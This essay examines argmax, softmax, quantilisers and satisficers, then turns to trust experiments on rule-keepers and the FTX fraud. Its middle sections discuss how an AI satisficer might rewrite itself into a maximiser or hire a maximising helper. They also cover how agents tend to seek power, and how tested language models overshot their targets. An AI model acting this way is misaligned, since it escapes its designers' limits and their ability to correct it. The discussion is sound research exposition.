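A commenter on the EA Forum made this objection in general terms, asking why we shouldn't use a non-naive argmax if the naive kind goes wrong. In the example with two causes, if the 100 people choose one after another and each goes wherever one more person would add the most, they end up split about 69 to 31, which is the best possible result, without softmax. A maximiser who counts the value of information will also explore.

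Leech and Kulveit call this "enlightened argmax" and accept that it could get all the benefits if perfectly coordinated people knew everything they needed to about every cause. But they argue that real people can't do the calculation well, and that most take the answer from a few central sources, such as 80,000 Hours, and adjust it a little for their own abilities. They add that you can always defend argmax by applying it to ways of deciding instead of actions, and they are happy for readers to take the post as saying that EA members often use argmax at the wrong level.

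One commenter on the post asked whether softmax comes any closer to enlightened argmax than an honest attempt at enlightened argmax would, and nobody answered directly. Another said the post had no proof that softmax is even approximately optimal. Two weeks after posting, a co-author commented that the post should have mentioned the Gittins index, a rule for dividing effort between exploring and using what you know, which is "optimal where softmax is highly principled suboptimal cope". The Gittins index is optimal only under certain assumptions, such as that the options are independent of one another.

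By "principled" the author meant that softmax has a short derivation from entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights *pᵢ* spread over the options. Suppose you want a high expected score but also value spreading out, so you maximise

Σ *pᵢsᵢ* − *T* Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one option to another gains nothing, so *sᵢ* − *T* log *pᵢ* must be the same for every option. *pᵢ* is therefore proportional to exp(*sᵢ*/*T*), which is softmax. This derivation doesn't explain why anyone should value entropy.

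One reason, given by a commenter, is that always backing whatever has done best so far can be disastrous when you have to learn from results as you go. Suppose cause A starts half a unit ahead of cause B, and each year the cause that is behind yields 1 unit while the leader yields nothing, so the lead changes every year. Over 100 years, someone who always backs the leader gets nothing, while someone who sticks with either cause gets 50 units. Choosing by softmax over the running totals gets about 38 units at *T* = 1 and 47.5 at *T* = 5.

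Computer scientists have proved that a method of this kind does nearly as well in the long run as the best single option, even against an opponent who sets the payoffs. But in the standard version, you find out each year how well every option would have done, whereas people trying to improve the long-run future often don't find out what even their own choice achieved.

### Where the scores come from

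Softmax, unlike argmax, depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If one option scores 10 and the others score 2 and 1, softmax at *T* = 1 gives the top one a 99.95% probability, so it barely differs from argmax. It therefore gives little protection when someone has wildly overestimated an option, which is when protection matters most. Raising the temperature would help, but you would need to suspect already that the estimate was too high.

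The weights also depend on the units of the scores and on how you divide up the list. Doubling every score in the table, from 3, 2 and 1 to 6, 4 and 2, raises the top option's share at *T* = 1 from 67% to 87%. With the original scores, if the option that scores 2 is really three similar projects that each score 2, listing them separately gives them 49% of the weight together and leaves the best option with only 45%.

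Softmax also ignores how badly an option could go. A commenter described three options with equal expected value. One has a 40% chance of being the best and a 35% chance of being the worst, while another has a 5% chance of being the best and can't do any harm. Softmax gives them equal weight, but someone who cares about keeping other people's trust would want to distinguish between them.

Another commenter agreed that the community should support several causes but doubted many of the post's reasons. The optimiser's curse, for instance, suggests your top option is worse than it looks, but that doesn't justify funding the second. Diminishing returns may also matter less than people think. If AI safety does ten times as much good per person as pandemic prevention, it might have to grow about tenfold relative to pandemic prevention before the two did equal good per person. For people focused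 on the long-run future, the commenter roughly suggested 50% on the top one to three issues, 20% on the next couple, 20% on exploring and 10% on other popular issues. This is similar to softmax, and the commenter thought EA's spending was already fairly close to what the post recommends.

If so, the post mainly changes what people can say about their work. One question in the FAQ is whether the post is just a formal excuse for doing normal things, and the answer includes the concession that "maths is therapy for a certain part of the audience". That seems a decent use for the maths if it lets people stop pretending their project is the best one.

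### When the top option is dishonest

Spreading effort over causes does nothing to stop a fundraiser from misleading donors. If she scores an accurate letter that would raise $40,000 at 4 and an exaggerated one that would raise $50,000 at 5, and chooses between them using softmax at temperature *T* = 1, she sends the exaggerated letter 73% of the time. She would still send it more than half the time at any higher temperature, because it has the higher score.

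She would do better to start from what trustworthy people ordinarily do. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, an AI design presented at a workshop in 2016, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action, perhaps based on how often a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. If Bob the assistant had picked at random from the fastest tenth of the ways assistants usually get people to meetings, he would almost certainly not have hired a skydiving instructor.

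Suppose the fundraiser collects 1,000 letters from charities she respects. Twenty of the letters are seriously misleading, and those twenty raise the most money. Sending a misleading letter costs an average of $15,000 in lost trust. With *q* = 0.1, she sends one letter chosen at random from the 100 that raise the most.

| How she chooses | Chance of a misleading letter | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
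| Any of the 1,000 letters | 2% | $300 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 4% | $600 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 20% | $3,000 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 100% | $15,000 |
| The top letter | 100% | $15,000 |

Each letter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen under the base and has at most a 1 in 100 chance when *q* = 0.1. No letter becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm can't be more than ten times as large. In general, it is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the base. This limit holds even if the fundraiser doesn't know which letters are misleading or how much damage they do. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post from the research institute where Taylor worked, no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher.

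This protection costs her some money, and it costs more when a few options are far better than the rest. If project values are lognormal with a median of 1, as in the earlier example of unequal payoffs, a project picked at random is worth 1.6 on average, and one picked by quantilising with *q* = 0.1 is worth 6.4. The best of a thousand projects is typically worth more than 20.

A commenter on the argmax post thought the EA community is already closer to quantilising than to maximising. That fits Karnofsky's view that most members practise moderation. Someone replied that this is mostly true, but that the run of posts warning about maximising suggests some members are exceptions.

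### When ordinary behaviour is the problem

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 letters are misleading, and these again raise the most. Then all of the top 100 are misleading, and a fundraiser who picks one of them at random is no more honest than a maximiser. The limit still holds, but it gives no protection here because ten times 30% is more than 100%. Similarly, in a field where sharp practice is normal, imitating the most successful people does little to keep a newcomer honest. MIRI notes that quantilisers also do poorly when the ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

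Repeated choices also increase the risk. With *q* = 0.1 and the original letters, a fundraiser who chooses a new letter every month has a 20% chance of misleading donors each time. Her chance of doing so at least once in a year is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%, compared with 21.5% if she had picked from all 1,000 letters. The chance of three misleading letters in a row rises a thousandfold, from 8 in a million to 8,000 in a million, because the factor of ten applies to each letter.

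She could avoid this by choosing a whole year's letters at once, from the best tenth of respected charities' years. No sequence of letters would then be more than ten times as likely as usual. But she would make only one selection a year instead of twelve, so she would raise less money. She would also need records of whole years, which are harder to find than single letters.

### Why a satisficer might start maximising

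MIRI describes quantilising as a formal version of satisficing. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a weakness of ordinary satisficing, which is that an AI system able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser.

Suppose such a system only needs its *expected* number of paperclips to reach 9, for instance by being 90% sure of having made 10. It could look for a plan that achieves this, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the planning. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected number, so its expected total is at least as high as a satisficer's. If planning is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the system has a reason to rewrite itself and no reason not to. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their makers find a very good way to forbid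 them from becoming maximisers.

A commenter invented a game show in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, can reach that target on average only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her average would be 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which would raise her average to 9.

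Other commenters replied that this depends on giving the satisficer a maximiser's preferences and then asking it to stop early. If Sally places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, nine and ten are equally good to her and she has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser of something with an upper limit. It might obsessively recount its paperclips to become a little surer that it has nine.

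The two kinds of agent also treat long shots differently. A satisficer that looks only at the expected number of paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that places no value on the tenth paperclip would much rather have nine for certain. People who give to speculative projects face a milder version of this choice.

Armstrong's inequality has an exception when other agents penalise you specifically for being a maximiser. Armstrong mentions this only in passing, but people normally face such penalties, as Parfit's traveller in the desert did. Someone who aims for a good-enough outcome therefore has a good reason not to become a maximiser, as long as others would notice the change.

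A satisficer can easily hire a maximiser. One commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper, which might carry on after the satisficer had what it wanted. For example, a fundraiser who needs $40,000 could employ an agency that keeps a share of everything it raises, so the agency would have a reason to continue after she reached her target. MIRI thinks a quantiliser can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser is rare among the actions it chooses from. That would protect the fundraiser only if the charities she copies seldom use such agencies.

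Searching less hard also leaves in place a tendency to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three. Averaged over every way of ranking the four outcomes, a maximiser and an agent using softmax both go through the second door three-quarters of the time, because each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a general version of this for many kinds of agent, including satisficers and quantilisers whose base treats every option alike. Whatever such agents want, they will tend to prefer positions that keep more outcomes within reach, which for people often means having money and influence.

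### Aiming for a range

An agent with a target range can fail by overshooting, so it has a reason not to become a maximiser. People often set themselves targets and lower them if they prove too hard, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in his theory of aspiration adaptation. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote to solve two economic problems. The students' grades depended on how well the programs did, and computing power was unlimited. None of the programs used the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about three-quarters dealt with the most urgent goal first, stopped at a good enough result, and lowered the target when necessary.

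In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that aims for an acceptable range instead of maximising a total score. The user specifies which quantities matter and which combinations of totals are acceptable, and the agent has to keep the expected totals within that set. For example, a user might ask it to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

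The agent first works out which totals it can achieve from each situation. At each step it can consider any action. If that action would push the expected total too far in one direction, the agent randomises between it and an action that pushes the other way, then passes an updated target to the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets a feasible target, provided the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which it can never return to an earlier situation.

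Many courses of action meet the target, so the agent can also apply other criteria, such as preferring actions close to what people normally do or avoiding positions from which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. They suggest choosing at random, with more weight on the safer actions, and note that a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

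The guarantee does not stop the fundraiser from misleading donors. Suppose the accurate letter would bring in only $35,000 this year and the exaggerated one $50,000, and her target is an expected total between $40,000 and $42,000. If these are her only letters, the method has her send the exaggerated one in one year out of three, on average, which brings the expected total to exactly $40,000. She meets her target, although she never raises an amount inside the range in any single year. Dima and colleagues discuss ways to reduce this variation. But to rule out the exaggerated letter, she would have to add false claims to her list of quantities and set the acceptable number at zero. That is a side constraint, and it would put her income target out of reach.

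### Whether language models keep to a target

In principle, a language model could aim for a range if told to. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each model ten times on each of four simple tasks, with 100 steps per run, and showed it the rules, the full history and a separate score for each objective.

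Both models did well when they had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. With two independent quantities, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second whether or not it needed more, leaving it 227 above the target at the end. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, and the quantity ended 10,978 above the target. At step 99 of that run, the model earned 325 points for the amount it added and lost about 110,000 for being over the target.

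Another task rewarded the models for building up two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units per step into the first total from step 11 onwards, and ended with 1,076 in that total and 154 in the other. An even split would have earned about 337 points before penalties, compared with 254 for these totals. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

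Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximiser, but a maximiser would have detected that it was losing points. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, that the models had started to copy their own recent answers. This fits the runs where a model kept repeating the same few numbers, although it doesn't obviously explain the steadily growing amounts. Some runs went well from start to finish, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. Both models are much less capable than those of 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

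## Whether people trust those who keep to rules, and whether they are right

The case for acquiring side constraints assumes that people trust someone who won't cross certain lines more than someone who calculates, and that they can tell the two apart. The case is stronger if that trust is well placed. Psychologists and economists have tested these assumptions, mostly using hypothetical trolley problems and experiments with small amounts of real money.

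### Trolleys and trust games

In the footbridge dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a very large stranger off a bridge into its path. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) showed American volunteers another person's answer to the dilemma. Some saw an answer in favour of pushing, arguing that five lives matter more than one, while others saw a refusal, arguing that killing is wrong whatever good it does.

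The volunteers then played a trust game with that person. Each volunteer could send the person any part of $0.30. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the person decided how much to return. Someone who expects little back should send nothing, so the amount sent is a rough measure of trust.

When 144 volunteers played for real money with one partner each, they sent an average of 59% of the money to partners who refused to push and 40% to partners who would push. The gap was 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider moderate. In a repeat with about 380 people, it fell to 0.31. Those people also rated how trustworthy their partners seemed. The gap in the ratings was 0.89 standard deviations, so they expressed much more distrust than they acted on.

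Everett and colleagues also varied the dilemma. In one version, a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor, so nobody has to push him. In another, a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker as a side effect. In a third, a soldier with his leg in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can prevent the torture only by killing him.

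| Dilemma | People | Sent to partners who refused to kill | Sent to partners who would kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Killing the trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference for the diverted trolley could easily be chance, but the one for the soldier probably isn't. So people don't trust someone more just for refusing to kill. They seem to distrust someone who would use a person's body as a tool, and to trust someone who would do what the soldier wants.

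In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier explicitly asked either to be killed or not to be killed. Volunteers sent more money to partners whose answer respected his request. Among those partners, the reason they gave, whether reducing suffering, a ban on killing or a duty to respect his wishes, made no detectable difference to the amount they were sent.

Both surgeons refuse to commit murder, Andrew because he abhors it and Bob only because of the consequences. In most of the experiments, the consequentialist partner endorses the killing, so they don't compare people like Andrew and Bob. The follow-up comes closer, since some partners reached the same verdict for different reasons, and volunteers hardly cared about the reasons. This is only mild evidence against the claim that people will prefer Andrew, because the volunteers played one round for a few cents, while a patient worries about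 what Bob's reasoning will lead to next year.

Visible reluctance may help a consequentialist's reputation, too. In an experiment with 292 people, volunteers rated a partner who would push the stranger as more moral if the partner had found the decision very difficult, but they didn't send that partner significantly more money.

### Trusting people who agree with you

FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one replication of this work, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, as successful. *The Adaptive Utility of Deontology* (2017) extends the finding by presenting the moral decisions differently. Later work suggests the finding is less general than it first appeared.

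Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, used a dilemma in which most people favour sacrificing one person to save others. Gas is leaking into a hospital room with several patients, and a doctor can save them by venting it into a room where a single soldier is on guard. The journal accepted the study plan before anyone collected data. Of 1,400 American participants, 930 remained after exclusions. Most of those excluded had failed a comprehension question that Bostyn and colleagues later thought confusing, but including them didn't change the main results.

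Each participant had ten credits to divide in each of eight trust games. Participants who would vent the gas sent about 2.7 more credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't, and those who wouldn't vent it sent about 1.5 more to partners who also refused. Most participants would vent the gas, so the consequentialist partners received more credits overall. Details of the dilemma, such as how many patients were at risk, mattered much less than agreement did.

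If these two figures held for other dilemmas, and a share *s* of the population favoured the sacrifice, the consequentialist partner's average advantage would be 2.7*s* − 1.5(1 − *s*) credits. The rule-keeper would do better only if *s* were below about 36%. In the footbridge experiments about 30% of people would push, so a preference for partners who agree with them could produce much of the original result.

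Everett and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because in most of their 2016 experiments the minority who would push trusted both kinds of partner about equally. They suggested that these people like those who agree with them but also trust rule-keepers, and that the two preferences cancel out. Bostyn and colleagues reanalysed a pilot study of 272 people and found the agreement effect in the footbridge dilemma as well. The two teams therefore disagree about whether rule-keepers gain any trust beyond what comes from agreement.

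Whether trust depends on agreement affects whose trust people in EA would win by keeping to a constraint. Most of the public rejects pushing the stranger, so a fundraiser who visibly shares that view should reassure donors. A much larger share of her colleagues may be willing to push. If trust depends on agreement, some of them will trust her less for refusing.

### Helping strangers before family

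Most of EA's demands on people don't involve killing. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) separated willingness to harm some people for the sake of others from willingness to help everyone equally. In one story, a grandmother who wins $2,000 can pay to fix her grandson's car or give the money to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. In another, a woman can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or rebuild strangers' houses after a flood.

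The 192 people who read one of these stories thought that a woman who put strangers first would make a worse friend and a worse spouse than one who chose her family, by nearly a standard deviation in each case. They thought she would make an equally good boss and a better president. They considered her just as moral, but much less loyal.

In a second study, 953 people played trust games with partners who had judged dilemmas of both kinds. They sent 20.1 cents to partners who opposed harming one person to save many and 17.2 cents to partners who supported it, a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. They sent 18.5 cents to partners who favoured family and 18.6 cents to those who favoured strangers. When Everett and colleagues looked at each dilemma separately, they found that the larger gap came from a story about injecting lab assistants to identify a vaccine, and was absent for the footbridge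 dilemma. They suspect that online volunteers have seen the footbridge dilemma too many times.

In a larger study of trust in leaders during the pandemic, run in 22 countries, Everett and colleagues (2021) also found that the two parts of utilitarianism affect trust differently. Myers and Everett (2025) found that participants distrusted utilitarian moral advice whether it came from a person or an AI adviser.

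So a fundraiser probably loses little of the public's trust by caring as much about distant strangers as about her neighbours. She loses more if people think she would harm someone for the greater good. Impartiality mainly harms her friendships, as Pettit's account would predict, and a rule against lying or killing wouldn't prevent that. Her friends would need to know that she will sometimes put them first.

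### Whether rule-keepers earn the trust

Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, measured how the trusted people behaved. Some participants could either keep $0.20 or send it all to a partner who had answered the trapdoor dilemma. If they sent it, the partner would receive $0.60 and could return any part of it. Other participants answered the dilemma and then took the partner's role.

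More people sent the money to rule-keepers (69%) than to consequentialists (58%). But rule-keepers returned 33.2% of what they received and consequentialists returned 34.4%, so senders gained nothing by trusting rule-keepers more. Sending 20 cents brought back an average of 19.9 cents from a rule-keeper and 20.6 cents from a consequentialist.

The study reports the gap in trust inconsistently. Its regression implies a gap of 21 percentage points, while its percentages imply 11.5, which wouldn't be statistically significant among 168 senders. Capraro and colleagues (2019) repeated the percentages in a correction to a chart without resolving the mismatch. The comparison of returns includes only 72 people, 38 of them rule-keepers. A sample that small can reliably detect only a large difference, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed it if rule-keepers were somewhat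 more trustworthy.

A second experiment by Capraro and colleagues tested generosity. Participants divided $0.20 between themselves and a stranger who had no say, and others guessed how much they would give. On average, people guessed that rule-keepers would give 30% and consequentialists 24%. Rule-keepers actually gave 22% and consequentialists 24%. The sample of 146 people making the division was better than in the first experiment, but still too small to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation. The paper's test of the difference in guesses repeats numbers from the first experiment, apparently by mistake.

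In 2017, Bostyn and Roets found, using hypothetical games, that rule-keepers seem more trustworthy than they are. They found an exception in a game where four people decide how much to contribute to a common pot. People expected rule-keepers to contribute more, and they did. In a pilot, Capraro and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma and found no difference in cooperation.

Some behaviour may be a better guide to trustworthiness than opinions about trolley problems. Jordan and colleagues (2016) let people decide whether to check the cost of helping before they agreed to help. Others trusted those who agreed without checking more, and those people did prove more trustworthy in a later game. Andrew could benefit from this if patients can see that he never stops to calculate. But the prospect of being trusted also gives people a reason to avoid calculating in front of others, and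 Jordan's participants did check less often when others could see them.

All of this concerns very small sums. Capraro and colleagues cite evidence that people are about as generous with moderate stakes as with tiny ones, but that generosity may fall when the stakes are very high. They think consequentialists may account for that fall. If so, constraints would matter most in the cases nobody has tested, since the temptations that worry critics of maximising involve far more than 60 cents.

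### Whether there are rule-keepers to find

A person's answer to a trolley problem might also be poor evidence of whether they keep to rules. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 people, mostly students, six choices between a better result and a cleaner way of acting. In one, which closely resembles the fundraiser's choice of letter, participants could direct €15 to a charity for children with cancer only by lying to another participant at that person's expense. When no lie was needed, 93% chose the donation over giving €2 to a stranger.

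Depending on the game, between 20% and 44% of people gave up the better result to avoid the objectionable means, but they were rarely the same people from one game to the next. Half of the participants chose the principled option in two or three of the six games, and almost nobody chose it in five or more. Answers to the trolley problem correlated at 0.16 with behaviour in the lying game, explaining less than 3% of the variation in who lied, and did not correlate significantly with behaviour in any of the ten other games. People who kept to principles were neither more nor less generous in general.

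Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had people make what looked like a real decision about which mice would get an electric shock, though no mouse got one. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, nearly 300 people answered hypothetical dilemmas, and just under 200 of them came to the laboratory a fortnight later. Their answers didn't predict what they did there. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied to critics that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a link equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15. The study could therefore have missed a weaker link.

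These results create a problem for Gauthier's model, in which some people are constrained and others aren't, and everyone tries to work out who is who. If most people keep to a principle in one situation and drop it in another, there may be few constrained people to recognise. A defender of self-modification can answer that the participants had never tried to acquire a constraint, and that a narrow one is enough. Donors need to know whether the fundraiser lies in appeal letters, not what she would do on a footbridge. But then we can learn little from the footbridge experiments about how much trust her constraint deserves.

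### How well strangers read each other

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let strangers talk briefly before playing a prisoner's dilemma, then asked each to predict what the others would do. The predictions were better than chance. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports the opposite result for similar conversations.

In Gauthier's model, constrained fundraisers can do worse than cheats even when people read new partners better than chance. Suppose everyone reads a new partner correctly with probability *a*. Two constrained fundraisers cooperate only if each recognises the other, which happens with probability *a*² if their judgements are independent. A cheat fools a constrained fundraiser with probability 1 − *a*. With the payoffs from the earlier donor-list example, constrained fundraisers do better than cheats only if *a*²/(1 − *a*) exceeds 1 + 1/*r*, where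 *r* is the share of fundraisers who are constrained.

| Share who are constrained | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 10% | 92% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time does clearly better, but the ratio is then only 0.9, and constraint requires a ratio above 2 even if almost everyone is constrained. If small talk reveals nothing, a fundraiser who cooperates with strangers because of a pleasant conversation does worse than a cheat.

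The required accuracy would be lower if a cheat gained less or did less damage. Colleagues also have years to learn whom to trust, so the evidence on strangers doesn't refute the argument for constraints among people who work closely together. But it does suggest that a donor or patient who meets someone once can judge that person by little except what they say.

### When looking trustworthy is cheap

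In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people are drawn to deontology or to trustworthiness. Crockett answered that we can't read other people's minds, so we use their judgements and decisions to infer how trustworthy they will be. If the judgements are weak evidence, anyone who states the popular one can gain trust they haven't earned. In the 2016 game with real money, partners who said they would not push the imaginary stranger paid nothing to say so and received about 18 cents instead of 12, before the experimenters multiplied the amount.

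This strengthens the objection that Bob could pretend to be like Andrew, at least with new patients, who can hear him express an aversion to murder but can't tell whether he has one.

Capraro and colleagues expect people to learn eventually that an opinion doesn't predict good behaviour, and to stop rewarding people for holding it. But they may learn slowly, because people mostly see the results of trusting those they chose to trust. A donor who avoids consequentialist fundraisers never finds out how honest they would have been.

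*Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal is honest only if it is worth sending for honest people and not for dishonest ones. Everett and colleagues suggested in 2016 that declaring a strict rule might meet this condition, because a cheat who declares one risks being exposed as a hypocrite. Suppose that saying "I never mislead donors" brings a fundraiser an extra $2,000 a year but adds $10,000 to what she loses if she is caught lying. A fundraiser who never lies gains the full $2,000, while one who lies gains from the declaration only if her chance of being caught that year is below 20%. Liars who are unlikely to be caught will therefore make the declaration too, so it only distinguishes honest fundraisers from liars who are likely to be caught.

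A sacrifice is harder to imitate than an opinion. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people decide whom to trust by watching who contributes to a joint effort. In the model, a contribution wins trust because the contributor gives something up, and it would do so even if it helped nobody. When observers can't be sure of someone's loyalty, they may demand the contribution even if that person claims to have a good excuse.

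A consequentialist will usually have an excuse for breaking a promise. Suppose a driver rescues an altruist from the desert after she promises to pay $500. Once safe, she can say that the money would do more good if she spent it on mosquito nets, and she may be right. But a dishonest traveller could say the same thing, so the driver learns much more about her if she pays.

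## What the collapse of FTX shows

Critics of maximising cite the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX more often than any other case. As a student, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to work on animal welfare. According to a Vox article quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away. Bankman-Fried went into finance and founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019.

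### Where the customers' money went

Judge Barrington Parker's opinion for a US appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) sets out the trial evidence. Much of it came from Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, who testified under cooperation agreements and so had a reason to blame him. But several gave similar accounts, and Parker notes that the appeal hardly disputed the evidence.

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda. He told the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and didn't invest it. Alameda was FTX's largest customer, and FTX let it run up negative balances. FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code, which gave it a $65 billion credit line. Some of the money customers thought they had deposited with FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

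In 2022 cryptocurrency prices crashed. Alameda's net worth fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. Other customer money went to investments, property and political donations.

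On 2 November 2022, a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Alameda held cryptocurrencies tied to FTX. These lost value as customers left, so the loss of trust also reduced the value of some assets that might have been used to repay customers. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. On 28 March 2024, the trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Prosecutors had asked for twice as long, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. An appeals court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September to review the case, and by late October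 it had not set a date to decide whether it would. He is also seeking a presidential pardon. The US Senate passed an unopposed resolution urging the president not to grant one, according to McKay (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*.

Customers have recovered more than many expected. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) puts total payments at 105% of customers' approved claims, though some claims are still in dispute. But the bankruptcy procedures value each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022, so customers miss any later rise in price. If a customer's coins were worth $10,000 that day and their price later quadrupled, the customer gets $10,500 for coins that would have been worth $40,000.

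In his appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got all their money back. The court answered that he defrauded them as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return it. On this point the law of fraud works like a side constraint, because it doesn't excuse the act on the grounds that the person expected a good result.

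### A bet he would keep taking

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about the average outcome, however widely the possible outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, with a small caveat, according to the philosopher Avram Hiller, who quoted the interview in a comment on Daily Nous.

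Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so someone who maximises expected value will accept every time. But a single loss leaves them with nothing, so the chance of having anything left after *n* rounds is 0.51^*n*.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Earths if you win every round | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
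| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but all of it comes from a single outcome with a 1 in 840 chance. However many rounds the player plans, adding another raises the expected value, so a maximiser never has a reason to stop, and a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1.

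Cowen made roughly this objection when he mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns a gamble with infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that you might instead "St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence". That is possible, but the chance of it after ten rounds is only one in 840.

A maximiser doesn't have to accept the same bet with money, because a second billion dollars may do less good than the first. If the good done grows with the square root of the money, doubling the money multiplies the good by only 1.41. On average, taking the bet would then do 0.51 × 1.41, or 72%, as much good as refusing it, and you would need a 71% chance of winning to break even. Hiller recalled Bankman-Fried saying that his donations would do nearly as much good per dollar all the way up to $1 trillion, but couldn't find the source.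 If he believed that, he had little reason to be more careful with money than with Earths. But that is a claim about charities, which a utilitarian could easily reject.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Bankman-Fried gave FTX about a 20% chance of success. Founders often accept long odds, and investors who back them know it. But FTX's customers had only agreed to keep their money on an exchange, so they had no reason to think they were sharing its founder's bets.

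Bankman-Fried's answer about imaginary Earths is also weak evidence of why he took customers' deposits. In experiments by Bénabou and colleagues, people's answers to a trolley problem barely predicted whether they lied. Ellison's testimony bears more directly on what happened at work. She said that Bankman-Fried's management made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal", but in Parker's account she doesn't trace his influence to any moral theory.

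### What he admitted was a front

The week after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried by message whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said that a lot of it was, and that he had needed to be good at talking about ethics because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent". Many readers concluded that he had never believed in effective altruism.

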